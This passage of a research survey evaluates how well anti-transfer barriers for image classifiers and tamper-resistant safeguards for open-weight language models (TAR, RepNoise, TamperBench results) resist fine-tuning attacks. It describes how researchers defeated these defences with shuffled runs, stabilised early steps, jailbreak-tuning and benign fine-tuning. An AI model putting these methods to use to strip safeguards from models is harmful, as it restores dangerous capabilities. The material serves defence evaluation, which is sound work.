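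Attack runs can also vary so much that an average describes none of them. Three runs at about 76% and two stuck at 10% would give nearly the same average and spread that Deng and colleagues report for Adagrad after 50 epochs. If that is what happened, an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average to get a model with 76% accuracy. Measures of an attacker's effort should include failed attempts and the search for good settings, and the reported accuracy should be that of the best run.

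A count of steps doesn't capture the effect of a defence that replaces layers with deep stacks, which makes each step slower and uses more memory. Hours on named hardware cover both this kind of defence and the kind that requires more steps. They also put ratios in context, since a tenfold increase is a small obstacle if the original time was a few minutes.

### A worked report for one model

The table below gives these measurements for one of Deng and colleagues' models, a SOPHON-protected CAFormer, with ImageNette as the source and CIFAR-10 as the target. The 50-epoch figures combine their results with their reported gains over training from scratch.

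| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate of guessing on the target | 10% |
| SA, unprotected and protected | 99.6% and 96.2% |
| TA at release, unprotected and protected | 9.3% and 10.0% |
| Attacker's data | Labelled CIFAR-10 images: 25,000 by the paper's description, 50,000 by its step count |
| Highest average TA of the protected model | 78.8% (Adadelta, 50 epochs, standard deviation 0.6) |
| Training from scratch with the same optimiser | About 65.4% |
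| Unprotected model with the same optimiser | 87.3% (20 epochs) |
| Share of the benefit left to the attacker | (78.8 − 65.4) / (87.3 − 65.4) = 61% |
| Least consistent attack | Learning rate of 0.01: 39.2% after 20 epochs, standard deviation 34.8 |
| Epochs to reach 50% with Adam | Unprotected 1, from scratch 1, protected about 20 |
| Epochs to reach 70% with Adam | Unprotected 1, from scratch never, protected between 20 and 50 |
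| Accuracy with fewer target images | No result |
| Attacks with source data | No result |
| Attacks with unlabelled target images | No result |
| Attacks on the inputs, or by distillation | No result |

The 61% figure is accurate only if the unprotected model would not improve much between 20 and 50 epochs, which seems a safe assumption because it had levelled off by epoch 15. With Adam the share is about 41%. Either figure gives a very different impression from the 15.2% TA in Deng and colleagues' main results, which used a shorter attack and a different optimiser.

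The rows for source data and unlabelled images are empty because NTLBench's results for them come from a different SOPHON model, with a different network and domain pair. Deng and colleagues mention a preliminary test with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of the full weights. They write that SOPHON remained effective but give no figures, so the test has no row.

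Filling in the row for fewer target images would take fairly little compute. Comparing the protected model, the unprotected model and training from scratch at five sample sizes, with five runs each, would take 75 runs, most of them on small datasets. The results would also cover the attackers most likely to want the model, because someone with 25,000 labelled images already has a reasonable alternative.

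## Testing against attackers who adapt: evidence from language models

The highest TA over a set of attacks is a poor measure of robustness if the tester ran those attacks badly, and poor settings probably ruined several of NTLBench's runs. Researchers who protect large language models have studied this problem more closely. Much of their work concerns adaptive attacks, which a tester chooses or tunes with knowledge of the defence.

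### How far the likeness goes

Hong and colleagues count defences against harmful fine-tuning as a form of NTL because these defences also limit what a model carries over from one kind of input to another. A safe model should answer harmless queries without extending that ability to harmful ones, even after further training. The methods are also similar; like SOPHON, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a prominent defence for language models, trains against simulated fine-tuning.

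Testers have to measure failure differently in the two problems. A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so each answer is right or wrong and the expected score from guessing is known. A language model writes free text, so someone has to judge whether it complied with a request and whether the answer was useful. Multiple-choice questions give the model a fixed list of answers, but they test only part of what it can do.

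A language model may fail to give a harmful answer because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) aims for the second by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, whereas an attacker facing a refusal only has to get the model to stop refusing. Barrier models seem closer to models that refuse, because they keep much of the blocked ability.

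### TAR and its simulated attackers

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a training method for models whose weights anyone can download. TAR first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles the model's internal representation of dangerous topics. It then trains the model against simulated 64-step attacks, while another term in the training objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

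In their main experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to restrict the knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They measured this knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. They attacked the biosecurity model with 26 simulated attackers and the other two models with 24 each. The attackers differed in settings such as training data, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent. General accuracy is the score on MMLU, a broad academic test, excluding subjects related to the restricted area.

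| Area | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Next-best method after attack (average) | General accuracy, no defence and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

By these averages, TAR did much better than earlier methods, but it lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points. Biosecurity was the most demanding of the three tests, because in the other two areas the undefended model scored only about 22 points above random guessing.

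Accuracy averaged 35.2% across the 26 biosecurity attackers. If two of them had restored it fully to 70.5% and the other 24 had left it at 28.1%, the average would have been only 31.4%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR resisted some attacks less well, including those using LoRA and similar methods or some learning rates outside the range used in training. They attribute this to the choice of simulated attacks and expect that developers can patch such weaknesses one at a time.

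TAR was less effective at preserving refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around the safeguards succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversational ability, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

### The same attacks run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR, along with RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards random noise. They used the weights that each defence's designers had released, and only the kinds of attack that those designers claimed it could resist.

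Qi and colleagues' smallest change was to shuffle the training examples. The original code presented them in a fixed order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. With shuffling, they ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. The original paper had reported biosecurity accuracy near chance for two of these attacks and about 45% for the third. In the new runs, the highest accuracy was above 60% for all three. The new results varied widely and their range included the reported figures, so the original test was accurate but showed only one possible outcome for each attack.

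RepNoise failed in much the same way. Its designers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of five shuffled runs left it about as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

Other small changes to the attacks and tests also affected the results. Attacks became more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' own training code with a widely used library, and small adjustments to the training settings made them more reliable still. For an early version of TAR, accuracy on the test questions rose from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning when the testers used the model's usual chat format and read its whole answer. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology questions.

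Qi and colleagues also investigated why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. The attack worked consistently when they chose settings that kept those steps stable. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a related problem during development, when an earlier loss function disrupted only the start of each simulated attack. After they changed the loss, the simulated attacks failed throughout, but the real attacks suggest that the protection still depended heavily on the first steps.

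Similar instability may explain why labelled fine-tuning destroyed several models in NTLBench.

Another experiment tested whether both defences had actually removed the knowledge they targeted. If they had, training the model on unrelated material shouldn't bring it back. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone largely restored it, much as TransNTL did for image classifiers.

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps and counted 28 biosecurity attackers. Twenty of them used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both succeeded. A revised version, which cites Qi and colleagues, claims resistance to hundreds of steps and uses 500 by default. The repeated attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so they refute the older claim more directly than the newer one.

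### TamperBench

These results came from close study of two defences. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies a common test to many models and searches for good attack settings in every case. It tests 21 open-weight language models against nine threats. Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence already added. Two of the threats represent ordinary users who fine-tune on harmless data and weaken the safeguards by accident. Six use harmful data in various forms, and one manipulates the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

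Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack, a total of 7,560 trials in the main experiment. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a test in which a second language model grades whether a response complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. The score runs from 0 to 1. They measured utility as accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They reported the most harmful configuration that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

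The limit on lost utility prevents the search from choosing a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its capability. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack had an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 18%, down from 59%. A ruined language model can therefore make an attack look more successful than it is, while a ruined classifier can make it look less successful.

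All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. For undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Testing with that attack alone would have missed the worst case for the other seven. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct were about as easy to attack as their eight-billion-parameter counterparts.

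CRL, a defence that trains the model to separate its representations of harmful and harmless text, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Under malicious attacks, however, its average was 0.85, the same as with no defence. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and its accuracy was 24% with a more lenient grader.

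The utility limit is less informative for a model this weak. An attacked version of TAR could pass with an accuracy of about 16%, because the limit is relative to the defended model's score. Such a model might be useless to an attacker who needed a capable one. A fixed minimum, such as 90% of the undefended model's accuracy, would show whether an attack had produced a model as useful as an unprotected one.

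The choice of grader also affects how good TAR looks. When Hossain and colleagues used a smaller model trained for grading, TAR's average harmfulness under malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The score also depends on both how willing a model is to comply and how well it answers. After attack, instruction-tuned Llama models refused about as often as their base versions but scored higher, apparently because they wrote better answers.

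### Giving the defence a fair chance

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, on three models each, with the default settings from the original papers. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended average. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models to between 7% and 9%, yet harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

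Some of these failures may come from the training setup. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's mixture of data, without the method's own selection step, reduced accuracy even more than CTRL did. Hossain and colleagues therefore suspect that the settings or the data sources caused the loss. CUPI-domain's collapse on DomainNet in NTLBench may also be due to the training setup.

They then tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, to work best against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and searched again for the best attacks on the tuned models. Under the weakened attack, tuning Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case. The tuned defences could therefore be useful to a company that screens its customers' data and limits their training,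 but not to one that publishes its weights.

TamperBench measures refusal and does not test defences that rely on the model lacking knowledge, so its results don't show whether the approach in *Deep Ignorance* would withstand attack. It also leaves out BECON, the 2026 defence designed to make fine-tuning slow.

Other work suggests that fine-tuning is too narrow a test. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that recent defences wrongly assume an attacker must teach the model harmful behaviour, and reports that simpler known strategies defeat them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) makes a similar argument about attacks that change only the prompt or the internal representations, which require far fewer resources than training. JailNTL exposed the same gap in the testing of image classifiers.

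Developers may not be running even the narrower tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models comprehensively evaluate the risks their models pose once someone removes the safeguards.

### NTLBench against the rules for a sound test

Qi and colleagues recommend that designers state which attackers a defence should resist, build attacks for that defence, and repeat them with different random seeds. TamperBench adds a search over settings and a limit on lost utility. The table compares NTLBench's published results with these rules.

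| Rule | NTLBench | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the attack for each defence | Tried five values for the defences' settings, but reports no search for the attacks | No |
| Build attacks around the defence | Includes TransNTL, which targets NTL barriers in general, but no attack designed for a single method | Partly |
| Vary the attacker's data and optimiser | Covers three kinds of data, but only one amount, and doesn't name the optimiser | Partly |
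| Repeat each attack with new random seeds | Reports no repeats | No |
| Check that the attacked model is still useful | Gives SA beside TA, but sets no minimum and does not rerun failed attacks | Partly |
| Report the worst case | Marks the most serious attack in each group, by OA in one group and TA in the others | Mostly |
| State the limits of the claim | Names the dataset pair and network, but draws conclusions about NTL methods in general | Partly |

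These gaps make NTLBench's ranking of the methods less reliable, but they do not weaken its conclusion that existing barriers are fragile, because better attacks could only strengthen that conclusion.

For classifiers, the utility rule should require the tester to rerun any attack that ruins the model on both domains. It should not require a minimum SA, because that would wrongly exclude some successful attacks.

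Tuning an attack by its TA requires target labels, which a tester has but an attacker may not. The tuned result is therefore a worst case rather than a prediction for a typical attacker. The worst case is still the right figure for a model with public weights, since many people can try different settings.

Compute is not much of an obstacle to searching over attack settings on NTLBench. Trying 40 configurations for each of its 75 combinations of method and attack would take 3,000 runs, and repeating the best configuration five times for each combination would add 375. Each run would train a small network on at most a few thousand images. TamperBench needed more than twice as many trials, on far larger models. Hong and colleagues promised further results for other networks and other amounts of data on their project page. Those results would fill some of the gaps but would not replace the search.

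A barrier could still be worth having if its designers described its limits precisely. Qi and colleagues give the example of burglary-resistant safes, some of which are certified to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. In those terms, SOPHON's CIFAR-10 model withstood 20 epochs of fine-tuning with Momentum, but not 50 with Adam.
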